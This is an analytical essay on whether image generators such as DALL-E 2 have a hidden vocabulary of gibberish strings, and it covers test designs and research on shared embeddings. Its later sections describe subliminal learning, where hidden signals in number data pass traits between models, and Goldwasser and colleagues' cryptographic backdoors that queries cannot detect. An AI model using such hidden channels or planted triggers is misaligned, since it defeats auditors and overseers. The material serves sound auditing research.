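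The sentence that surrounds a word can also create false matches, so researchers should use several different sentences, both to collect strings and to test them. One of Daras and Dimakis's prompts asked for "the word vegetables written in 10 languages", which can lead the model to draw misspelled translations. If only strings from that prompt produce matches, they are probably misspelled words from real languages such as French and German. This explanation is weaker if strings from subtitles and book covers also produce matches.

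None of these controls works if researchers can choose the strings and meanings after seeing the pictures. The Conversation warned in 2022 that people had picked the publicly shared DALL-E 2 images from among many. Researchers should therefore record the topics, the spelling rule, the number of strings and the analysis before the first re-prompt. A string from the vegetables prompt that produces birds then counts as a miss, even if it does so reliably.

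### Checks that need the weights

Re-prompting can show that a string leads to a concept, but not where in the model the connection arises. Access to the model's internals allows three further checks.

The simplest test is to find the string's nearest neighbours. Researchers compute the string's text embedding and its cosine similarity with the embeddings of, say, 50,000 ordinary words. This would test Daras and Dimakis's conjecture that the bird string lies close to "bird". The calculation involves no randomness, so running it once is enough. It can also reveal an association with a concept that is too weak to show in the pictures. If the string produces birds but isn't unusually close to any word for a bird, the model's later stages are probably responsible.

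Every string has a nearest neighbour, so a match matters only if it is unusually close. Suppose the bird string has a cosine of 0.72 with "bird". If a thousand random nonwords average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the string is three standard deviations above average, but if they average 0.70, it hardly stands out. Researchers should also look beyond the top word, because a string can lie between two concepts, as when Matsuhira and colleagues mixed "calf" and "cave".

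Words may also be neighbours in a text encoder because they are spelled alike. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used their sharp and round nonwords to define a direction, then sorted about 5,500 English nouns along it. When they based the direction on pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the nonwords, the results made sense, with "yolk" and "butterball" at the round end and "shard" and "hexagon" at the sharp end. When they based it on CLIP's text embeddings of the nonwords, the sharp end included "task", "exit" and "talkativeness". Those aren't sharp things, but "task" and "exit" consist entirely of letters that the sharp nonwords could contain, so the encoder was probably responding to spelling as well as meaning.

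Another check is to remove one token at a time and regenerate the pictures from the same initial noise. Researchers who run the model on their own computer can remove one token without changing the others, whereas deleting letters from the prompt might change them. If the full string produced birds in 20 of 20 pictures, and removing "plo" left 3 while removing any other token left at least 18 (invented numbers), "plo" would account for most of the effect. If the effect disappeared whichever token was removed, the string would be working as a unit. A true word might behave that way, but so might an arbitrary point found by a search, so this check is better at confirming that pieces of the string explain the effect than at confirming a vocabulary.

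The most informative check is to swap activations between prompts:

1. Run "a painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" and save the activations at every layer.
2. Run "a painting of" followed by a control nonword with the same number of tokens, from the same initial noise.
3. Repeat the control run, but at one layer replace its activations with the saved ones.
4. See whether a bird appears, then try the next layer.

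If step 4 produces a bird, the replaced activations were enough to cause it. Researchers can go through the layers to find where the string starts to act like "bird", then do the same with the real word. If both take effect at the same layers and in the same way, the model processes the string much as it processes a word for birds. Re-prompting can't distinguish this shared processing from two separate routes that both end in a bird. Sparse autoencoders could add detail by showing which features changed.

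The same technique can test whether the text a model draws encodes the topic of the prompt. Researchers could run the subtitles prompt for vegetables and for boats, then swap activations between the two runs only in the part of the picture with the lettering. If the letters don't change consistently with the topic, the drawn text doesn't encode it, and any match between drawn and typed text would have to be a coincidence.

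### The closest published experiment

No published study appears to have run the full test. *Morphological Addressing*, a single-author preprint, comes closest to testing one part of it, whether the same string gives the same concept each time. It compared 354 strings on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of these, 200 were nonwords built from English sound clusters such as "cr-", and the controls were 100 pronounceable strings, 50 strings of consonants and 4 known words. The study put each string into the prompt "a …" and generated 16 pictures from it, 5,664 in total.

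The score for a string was the share of its 16 pictures whose nearest neighbour, among all 5,663 other pictures, came from the same string. The researcher measured nearness with CLIP embeddings. If the pictures were scattered at random, the score would be 15/5,663, or about 0.003.

| Strings | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
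| Random pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 |

Even the consonant strings averaged far more than 0.003, though their median was zero, so a minority of them accounted for the whole average. This is good evidence for Joscha Bach's argument that a meaningless string can have a consistent effect. The scores might have been higher if each string had had its own random seeds. All the strings used the same 16 seeds, and pictures that start from the same noise tend to look alike, so a picture's nearest neighbour is more likely to come from another string.

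The gap between 0.371 and 0.209 is far too large to be luck, and the preprint attributes it to the sound clusters. Ordinary English words inside the strings are a simpler explanation. Each string joined one of ten openings to one of ten middles and added an ending. About a quarter of the hundred possible opening-middle pairs are English words, including "sloth", "skunk", "broom" and "sludge". A dictionary check removed strings that were themselves words, but not longer strings that contained one.

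The preprint examined only strings with a perfect score more closely. Of seven in the main group, it disqualified "crashor" and "groomus" partly because they contain "crash" and "groom", yet it kept "crashax" and "broomix". Applying the same rule to all seven would leave only "snudgeoid", which produced robots, or one string in 200. In the group of only 50 consonant strings, "wtxmtb" also had a perfect score. Perfect consistency is therefore rare, but it doesn't require a meaningful string.

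The experiment also used only one sentence, and it didn't combine strings or take any from the lettering in the generator's own images. It shows that matched controls on this scale are practical, and that every string has to be screened for real words, not just the most successful ones.

### Running the test on current generators

The worked design needs garbled text, and the generators of 2025 and 2026 produce much less of it. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to put the required wording in quotation marks and to spell unusual words letter by letter. One sample prompt describes a football team celebrating a victory and leaves any lettering to the model. All three published pictures have a sign that reads "CHAMPIONS", and using that word as a prompt would only test whether the model can interpret an ordinary English word.

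OpenAI chose those examples, and the guide gives no error rate. It also advises users to check spelling and legibility, so mistakes evidently still happen. Researchers could look for them in dense or very small text, but would probably collect fewer strings. With 40 strings instead of 200, we would expect 2 hits by chance, and it would take 5 to get below the usual 5% threshold. That is a hit rate of 12.5% instead of 8%, so a weak effect would be easier to miss. Many of the remaining errors may also be near-misses like "waeles", which the spelling control would remove.

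A test can also fail because software rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for developers, lists a field called "revised_prompt" that the service can return with a picture. If software has turned "Vicootes" into "a bowl of fresh vegetables", the picture doesn't show how the image model responds to "Vicootes". OpenAI's *Image generation* also describes a route for conversations, where the user's text goes to a language model that then calls the image model as a tool. Any meaning that the string seemed to have might come from the language model's guess.

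Researchers testing a service that may rewrite prompts should send their prompts straight to the image model, save the revised prompt for every picture, and exclude pictures whose revised prompt changed the string. If the service returns no revised prompt, it may still have rewritten the original. The image model also plans before it draws. OpenAI lets users set the amount of planning to low, medium or high, with high as the default, but lists no setting that turns it off. Low would be the best choice, because planning gives the model another chance to interpret a nonword as something familiar.

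Current services can still be used to test whether made-up nonwords give consistent pictures, work in different sentences and combine, provided the prompts reach the model unchanged. For testing the match between drawn and typed text, it is better to use an older generator with public weights, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a CLIP text encoder, often garbles its lettering and allows all the white-box checks. The worked design uses 2,000 re-prompted pictures, fewer than half as many as *Morphological Addressing* used, so cost isn't a serious obstacle. A positive result would show that an image generator can have a hidden vocabulary, but it wouldn't prove that DALL-E 2 had one.

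## Whether separately trained models share an encoding

We could learn more about DALL-E 2 from a hidden vocabulary in Stable Diffusion 1.5 if the two models shared an encoding. "Sharing an encoding" could mean that text and images have matching encodings inside one model, that two models have matching encodings despite being trained separately, or that two models have matching encodings because they began as copies of the same weights. The evidence is very different in these three cases, and none of it directly shows that models share nonwords.

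### Text and images inside CLIP

CLIP's training pushes a picture and its caption towards similar embeddings, so we might expect the two to end up in about the same place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that they don't. The researchers embedded 5,000 pictures and their captions, with every embedding scaled to length 1, and measured the distance between the centres of the two groups:

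gap = ‖mean of image embeddings − mean of text embeddings‖

Images and texts occupied completely separate regions, with a gap of 0.82 between them on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart. The researchers named this the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of data, such as text or images.

CLIP can still match captions to pictures, because a caption only has to be closer to its own picture than to other pictures. In this invented example, the first of three entries records whether the input is a picture or a text:

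| Embedding | Cosine with bird photo (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Cosine with vegetable photo (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird photo (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.36 |
| Caption "a bird" (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.28 | −0.36 |

The bird photo is closer to the vegetables than to its own caption, yet the caption still picks out the right photo.

Real CLIP embeddings seem to follow this pattern. In Liang and colleagues' data, the average cosine was 0.47 between two pictures and 0.51 between two captions. If those figures and the gap of 0.82 come from the same version of CLIP, the average cosine between a picture and an unrelated caption must be about (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2 = 0.15. This helps explain why, in the experiments with sparse autoencoders, the cosine between pictures and labels that fitted them well was only about 0.2.

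Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. First, a network's embeddings lie in a narrow cone even before training, and different random starting weights give different cones. (In an untrained image network, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99.) CLIP has two encoders, so its image and text embeddings start out in separate cones. The second cause is the training itself. When the researchers moved the trained image and text embeddings closer together, CLIP's training error went up.

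They then trained new CLIP models on a smaller collection of pictures. With ordinary starting weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When they reduced the starting gap to 0.04, it grew to 0.75. So the starting weights affect the size of the gap, but training produces one even when there is almost none at the start.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more to training. In an idealised setting without the proposed causes, such as separate starting cones, a gap still remained at the end, and the paper uses the name "contrastive gap" instead. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further explanations, including insufficient training and captions that leave out much of what the picture shows. It also reports that narrowing the gap after training can make a model worse at its tasks. Researchers haven't settled the cause, but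 *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes a pronounced gap as common in models like CLIP.

The gap between text and image embeddings affects how to test for a hidden vocabulary. A researcher who looks up a nonword's nearest neighbours should compare it with other texts, because its cosine similarity to pictures will be low whatever it means. The gap may also explain why DALL-E 2 drew better pictures with its prior, the stage that turns a text embedding into an image embedding. Without the prior, the decoder gets a text embedding where it expects an image embedding.

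### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The embeddings of two separately trained models usually can't be compared entry by entry, and may not even have the same number of entries. But researchers can test whether both models treat the same things as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models increasingly do, and that large models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the models recover something about the world that casts them.

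Their main score compares lists of nearest neighbours. For item i, let S₁(i) be its k nearest neighbours in one model and S₂(i) its k nearest in the other. The score for the item is

m(i) = (number of items in both S₁(i) and S₂(i)) / k

and the overall score is the average over all items. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave pictures to the first and the matching captions to the second.

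Suppose k is 3. The vision model's nearest neighbours for a photo of a sparrow are a robin, a finch and a brown leaf. The language model's nearest neighbours for the photo's caption are the robin, the finch and a nest. The models share two of three neighbours, so the sparrow scores 0.67. If three other items score 0.33, 0 and 0.33, the overall score is the average of the four, 0.33.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and set k to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. Unrelated lists would share about 10 × 10/1,023, or 0.1 of a neighbour, so the highest score is about 16 times the chance level but far from full agreement. The researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or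 a real difference.

The theoretical part of the paper explains why models might converge at all. In a simplified world, some kinds of contrastive training make the similarity of two things equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If birds appear in 1% of scenes, wings in 2% and both in 0.5%, the ratio is 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 25, and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. A model trained on pictures and a model trained on text would arrive at the same similarities, because both learn from the same world.

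The argument holds only if every picture and every text carries complete information about the scene. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real ones don't, and cite "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that no picture conveys. But they found that longer, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, as the argument implies.

The argument makes no prediction about gibberish. A string that never occurred has a probability of zero, so its PMI with birds is undefined (0/0). The argument gives a reason to expect separately trained models to agree about birds and wings, which occur together in the world, but not about "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

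### Criticism and retests

The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, a standard measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and found only a very weak trend. They argue that two models needn't agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is a reasonable defence of looking only at close neighbours, but it narrows the claim to those neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

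*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retested the hypothesis and proposes an "Aristotelian" view in its place. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the retest implies that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as models grow. The original procedure is open to this problem because Huh and colleagues compared the models layer by layer and kept the highest score, and larger models tend to have more layers. But simple chance can't explain all of the agreement. If the neighbour lists were unrelated, even the best of several hundred comparisons should score below about 0.015, a tenth of the reported maximum. The criticism therefore weakens the evidence that agreement increases with model size more than the evidence that some agreement exists.

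*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to the word "Platonic". It accepts that embeddings from different models align but rejects the idea that they approach an ideal. It argues that Huh and colleagues' endpoint is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This seems right as a criticism of the wording, though a defender could say that the models converge on a representation *of* the distribution. The question of shared strings depends only on how far the models agree, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

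### Translating embeddings without paired examples

A stronger test is to translate one model's embeddings into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text models with a method called vec2vec. The method uses a million embeddings from each model, computed from different texts, with no information about which embeddings correspond.

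This is possible if the two collections have the same irregular shape. Suppose that three texts form a triangle with sides 1, 2 and 2.5 in one model, and three texts form the same triangle in the other, turned to a different angle. The lengths of the sides show which corner goes with which. With three equal sides, nobody could tell. Real collections have a million points and never match exactly, so vec2vec trains a network to find the translation. The training has four aims:

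- A second network, which learns to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should be unable to do so.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- An embedding that goes to the other model and back should also return to where it started.
- Two texts should be as similar after translation as before.

The researchers tested the result by translating one model's embedding of a text and finding the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings from the other model. GTR, GTE, E5 and Granite are text models.

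| Translation | Average cosine with the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% |
| CLIP to Granite | 0.74 | 72% |
| Granite to CLIP | 0.78 | 35% |
| GTE to CLIP | 0.62 | 0% |

The results in the first two rows are remarkable because guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time, but those in the last row are close to guessing. The translation worked least well for CLIP, the model that matters most here.

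The cosines are less informative than the rankings. A simpler comparison method reached a cosine of 0.76 from Granite to CLIP but ranked almost no text correctly. When all of a model's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, as Liang and colleagues found, even a wrong answer has a high cosine with the right one.

Jha and colleagues conclude that text models share a universal structure. Their results support this for the models they tested, but their method was unstable and needed a lot of data. They ran the training from several starting points and kept the best result. When the training did not aim to preserve similarities, accuracy from GTE to GTR fell from 91% to zero. It fell to 1% with only 10,000 GTE embeddings, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) proposes a simpler version of the method that uses only linear transformations.

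Three of the models (GTE, E5 and Stella) were built on BERT, an earlier language model. Their embeddings could be matched almost perfectly without translation. From GTE to E5, the correct text ranked first essentially every time, with an average cosine of 0.68. Between models with different foundations, the untranslated cosine was about zero. The three models probably match because they started from BERT's weights and later training didn't move them far apart. Starting from the same weights can therefore make embeddings directly interchangeable, which similar geometry alone does not.

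### Subliminal learning

The most striking effect of common ancestry is in language models, where a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who call this subliminal learning, first reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

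Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, describe the usual design, which they also followed:

1. Take a language model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Give the teacher some random numbers and ask it to continue the sequence.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This is the student, and it never gets the instruction about owls.
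5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than it did before training, and the effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The same numbers had much less effect on a Llama model, which belongs to a different family. It named cats in only a few percent of answers, up from 0 in 1,000. Each setting had one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per model showed the same contrast.

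Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on unrelated replies from a teacher that was good at counting letters scored 59.8% on that task, compared with 26.6% for a control. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%), even though it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

#### Why a shared start helps

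Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument is about the first steps of training. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and that g says how much the model's output on number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's output on numbers then differs from the student's by about g·Δ. To close that difference, training moves the student by η(g·Δ)g, where η is the step size. Multiplying this movement by the teacher's change gives

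(student's movement)·Δ = η(g·Δ)²

A square can't be negative. So the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, whatever the training data are about.

A model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate the consequence. Its output on numbers is 2a + b, its preference for owls is a, and both weights start at zero. The teacher acquires its preference for owls through an increase of 1 in a, which also raises its output on numbers by 2. The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match that output of 2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, its first step raises a by 0.4 and b by 0.2, so its preference for owls rises to 0.4. If a student from another family has an output on numbers of 2b, the same training changes only b, and its preference for owls, still given by a, stays at zero.

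The argument applies only to small changes and to a student that learns from the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the usual experiment gives the student sampled numbers. It shows that the student moves towards the teacher overall, but doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait.

#### Is a shared start necessary?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small Pythia language models whose training histories are public. They varied the starting weights and the order of the original training data separately. For each student trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward a target animal, they trained controls on numbers from an unbiased model. They then counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

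| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore does not require the same starting weights. In the last row, chance would rarely have pushed the share above about 2%. But without the same starting weights, most runs showed no effect and the typical gain was tiny. The second row is the most informative, because those models had the same starting weights but read the same data in a different order, and they lost most of the effect seen when the model was the same.

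Tang and colleagues found a different pattern when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of from sampled numbers. Transfer occurred in all four conditions, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. This is weaker evidence of a shared code because the list includes the probabilities of animal names. When the researchers removed those names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply.

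Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is real but uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the basic result and found that it varied with the trait, the task and the model. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights.

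#### What the numbers carry

An encoding that one model can use and people can't read is close to what Daras and Dimakis had in mind. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia models, the random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect. The teacher's preference for cats apparently makes certain numbers slightly more common, and that alone can account for much of the effect. But in OLMo models, the random sequences kept only 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect.

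The number 087 comes closest to being a secret word. As Amjith and colleagues recount, Zur and colleagues showed in 2025 that raising a language model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of "087", and that putting "087" in the prompt can make the model favour owls. This match between what a model produces and what it responds to is the fourth property of a hidden vocabulary, which DALL-E 2's gibberish never clearly showed. But "087" means "owl" only in the sense that it makes owls more likely.

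Almost all of this work is on language models. The main exception is an experiment by Amjith and colleagues on the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1, whose text encoder is a language model, Qwen3-VL. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL, called students, on a teacher's numbers, then replaced the original encoder with these copies and left the rest of the generator unchanged. With a leopard student, the prompt "A spotted animal." produced leopards 9.4 percentage points more often than with the original encoder (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 16.7). Across the animals they tested, the increases ranged from 4.2 to 9.4 points. Colours and art styles barely changed.

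The researchers attribute the difference to how the student's change is spread across tokens. Training on numbers shifts the encoder's activations in much the same direction for every token. A small shift across the whole prompt can change which animal appears, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the token "dress", so changing it takes a large shift at that token.

Students also picked up the topic more than the attitude. On prompts about a loved animal, students of a teacher that hated cats made the generator draw more cats, by 7.8 points, compared with 16.5 points for students of a teacher that loved cats.

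Amjith and colleagues found the signal in the students' weights, though it was invisible in the numbers. They compared each student's weight changes with the directions for 12,688 English words. The trait ranked first for 24 of the 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten".

### From similar geometry to shared strings

These results don't make it likely that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would mean birds in every image generator. Neighbour scores and embedding translation both start from real texts and pictures, so two models could agree perfectly on those and still disagree about a nonword. For example, both models might give "bird" and "sparrow" a cosine of 0.9, and "bird" and "vegetable" 0.3. The first model might split the nonword into pieces that appeared in bird names in its training data and give it a cosine of 0.8 with "bird", while the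 second splits it differently and gives it 0.3.

Shared geometry also leaves the coordinates open. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". A translator such as vec2vec could supply the transform and carry the bird string's embedding from one model to another. It might arrive near the second model's birds. But the second model's users type strings, not embeddings, and there may be no string that leads to that point. The translator's training on ordinary text may not help with gibberish either. From GTR to E5, it ranked the right text first for 84% of texts like those in its training and for 1% of medical records. (The medical records may also be harder to tell apart, since the average cosine hardly fell.)

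Similar geometry does make it reasonable to test whether a string that works in one generator works in another. If a string leads to birds in one generator, other generators will probably have a region for birds with much the same neighbours. Whether the string reaches that region depends on how each model maps letters to embeddings, and models can share that mapping in two ways. They may have learned from the same real words, which would explain why some of Millière's hybrid nonwords worked in both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, and perhaps why optimised prompts partly carry over between language models. Or they may contain the same text encoder. Two generators with identical encoders give every string the same text embedding, even when the string's link to a concept is accidental, and differ only in the images they produce from it.

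Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by taking nonwords that work in one generator and testing them in two others, one with the same text encoder and one with a different encoder and tokenizer. Strings that work in all three probably owe their effect to real words, while strings that work only in the two generators with the same encoder would point to a quirk of that encoder, whether a learned code or an accident. Such strings may be easier to find now than in 2022, because developers increasingly build image generators around a few publicly available language models.

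## What outputs alone can and cannot reveal about a model

Researchers can no longer run DALL-E 2, so they can't include it in new comparisons of nonwords across generators. In 2022, only a handful of researchers and creative practitioners could use the model, as The Conversation reported, and even they could only generate or modify pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI could compute the embedding of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and compare it with that of "bird", so neither side of the dispute had the most direct evidence about the string.

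### Access to DALL-E 2 since 2022

By spring 2024, OpenAI had closed the DALL-E 2 website to new users and removed the field for entering prompts, according to DesignTAXI's *OpenAI Discontinues Pioneering Text-To-Image AI Generator, DALL-E 2*. Developers could still use OpenAI's API to send prompts to the model from their own software. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 14 November 2025 and removed it from the API on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models.

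Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that ChatGPT would lose its DALL-E tool in August 2026. This made no difference to testing the disputed strings, which came from DALL-E 2, because ChatGPT had already moved to DALL-E 3 by 2024.

As a result, outsiders can't repeat the 2022 experiments or measure rates that nobody published at the time, such as how often nonwords in general produced birds, or how reliably "Wa ch zod rea" produced seafood. The surviving pictures can't be used to estimate these rates, since people chose which ones to share. Anyone can still compute the bird string's embedding with the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion, but DALL-E 2 used a different version of CLIP, so the result would be indirect evidence at best.

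Replication now depends on OpenAI's cooperation. The company could presumably still run the tests if it has kept the weights, and it tells developers that it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after the shutdown date.

### Loab

Loab is a harder case, because only the person who found her knows which model to query. In September 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson described a woman who kept appearing in pictures from an image generator. Swanson declined to name the software. The discovery went roughly like this:

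1. Swanson entered "Brando::-1". The negative weight asks for a picture as unlike Marlon Brando as possible. The generator drew a skyline logo with the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS".
2. Swanson typed that lettering back in, again with a negative weight, as "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". The pictures all showed the same older woman, who looked devastated and had red patches on her cheeks.
3. Swanson used her picture as a prompt and combined it with other pictures. She kept coming back, often in gory scenes.

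The second step is a kind of re-prompting, though the words "skyline logo" may have mattered more than the gibberish. The opposite of the opposite of Brando was an unrelated woman, Loab, rather than Brando, so a negative weight doesn't work like a minus sign in arithmetic. This result isn't very mysterious, because a prompt that only specifies what to avoid leaves nearly everything open. Loab could be one of the generator's default pictures.

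Her persistence in the third step is also less surprising than it sounds, because Swanson was feeding the generator pictures of her. It is odder that Swanson diluted the pictures until she disappeared, then combined them with each other and saw her again. Swanson speculated that she occupied an isolated region of the model's internal space, close to gruesome imagery. That may be right, but the diluted pictures could also have kept traces of her, such as the colouring of her face, or Swanson may have looked at many pictures and noticed only the ones that resembled her. Someone with the weights could measure how isolated the region is, but without the model's name, nobody else can even check whether she appears.

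### Why nobody can try every string

Unlimited access to a known model wouldn't allow a complete search either. CLIP's original list has 49,152 tokens, so there are 49,152³ sequences of three tokens, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Suppose that a researcher generates ten pictures for each sequence, at 1,000 pictures a second:

| Tokens in the string | Possible sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,152 | 8 minutes |
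| 2 | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 280 days |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 4 | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 billion years |

The bird string has at least four tokens. (The counts are somewhat too high, because BPE would merge some neighbouring tokens into others, so nobody could type those sequences.)

There are too many possible strings to test them all, but finding some that work is much easier. If one nonword in 1,000 produced images of birds, a researcher who tried 3,000 random nonwords would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Someone with the model's weights can also use gradients to search for strings that produce a chosen target, as Wen and colleagues did. The number of possible strings is therefore mainly a problem for showing that a model has no hidden vocabulary.

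#### The rule of three

Suppose that a researcher tests n random nonwords and none has a stable effect. The true share p of nonwords with such an effect could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 nonwords without a success, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such nonwords work. As in the worked design for re-prompting, n is the number of strings, not pictures.

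A low share can still be a large number of strings. One per cent of the three-token sequences is 1.2 trillion. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the researcher would have to test three billion strings, which would take about a year at the speed in the table. Even then, 120,000 three-token strings could have the effect.

The limit also applies only to the kind of string the researcher sampled. Daras and Dimakis took their strings from lettering that DALL-E 2 had drawn, a tiny and unusual subset of all possible strings. A thousand failures with random token sequences would provide almost no evidence about that subset. They also wouldn't reassure anyone worried about rare misbehaviour, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

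### Planted behaviour that queries can't find

Sampling might miss a rare string by chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can also plant behaviour that no feasible number of queries will reveal, even if the tester chooses them cleverly.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of its details. A hidden mechanism that allows this is called a backdoor. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds that it works well.

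The proof uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. The company builds the check into the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature. The classifier behaves normally unless the signature is valid, in which case the hidden mechanism decides the output.

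Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 2¹²⁸ possible entries is valid for a given message. A tester who made a billion random guesses a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding a valid entry. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

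The result depends on several assumptions:

- The developer is dishonest and plants the behaviour on purpose.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.
- The tester has realistic computing power.
- The model is a classifier, although the idea doesn't seem specific to classifiers.

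Nobody has accused OpenAI of planting the bird string, and cryptography would not protect a vocabulary that arose by accident. Daras and Dimakis found their strings by hand, so those strings weren't hidden in this sense. The theorem matters for models more generally. If the developer might be dishonest, we can't conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour just because many people have queried it and found none.

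Access to the weights would only partly help with this backdoor. Someone reading the network might notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise it, but they still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of simple network, each with one hidden layer whose weights are random. Their proof also relies on more specific assumptions, for example that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard to solve. They call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether something similar is possible for networks trained in the usual way. So even white-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find planted behaviour.

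### What other kinds of access add

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The rule of three's guarantee, for example, depends on the tester sampling at random from the prompts that matter.

Several of their other points apply to the DALL-E 2 dispute. Testers choose the inputs, so their expectations shape the results, and they can't examine the parts of a system separately. DALL-E 2's text encoder, prior and decoder all lie between a prompt and a picture, and a user who gets birds can't tell which part is responsible.

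Casper and colleagues also distinguish white-box access from what they call outside-the-box access, which means information about how developers built and deployed the model, including its training data. For the bird string, each kind of access would answer different questions:

| Question | Queries | Weights | Training captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string give birds more often than other nonwords do? | Yes | Yes, by running the model | No |
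| Is its embedding unusually close to "bird"? | No | Yes | No |
| Which stage of the model produces the birds? | No | Yes | No |
| Did the string ever appear in a caption? | No | No | Yes |

A simple text search would answer the last question. Everyone in the dispute seems to have assumed that the answer is no.

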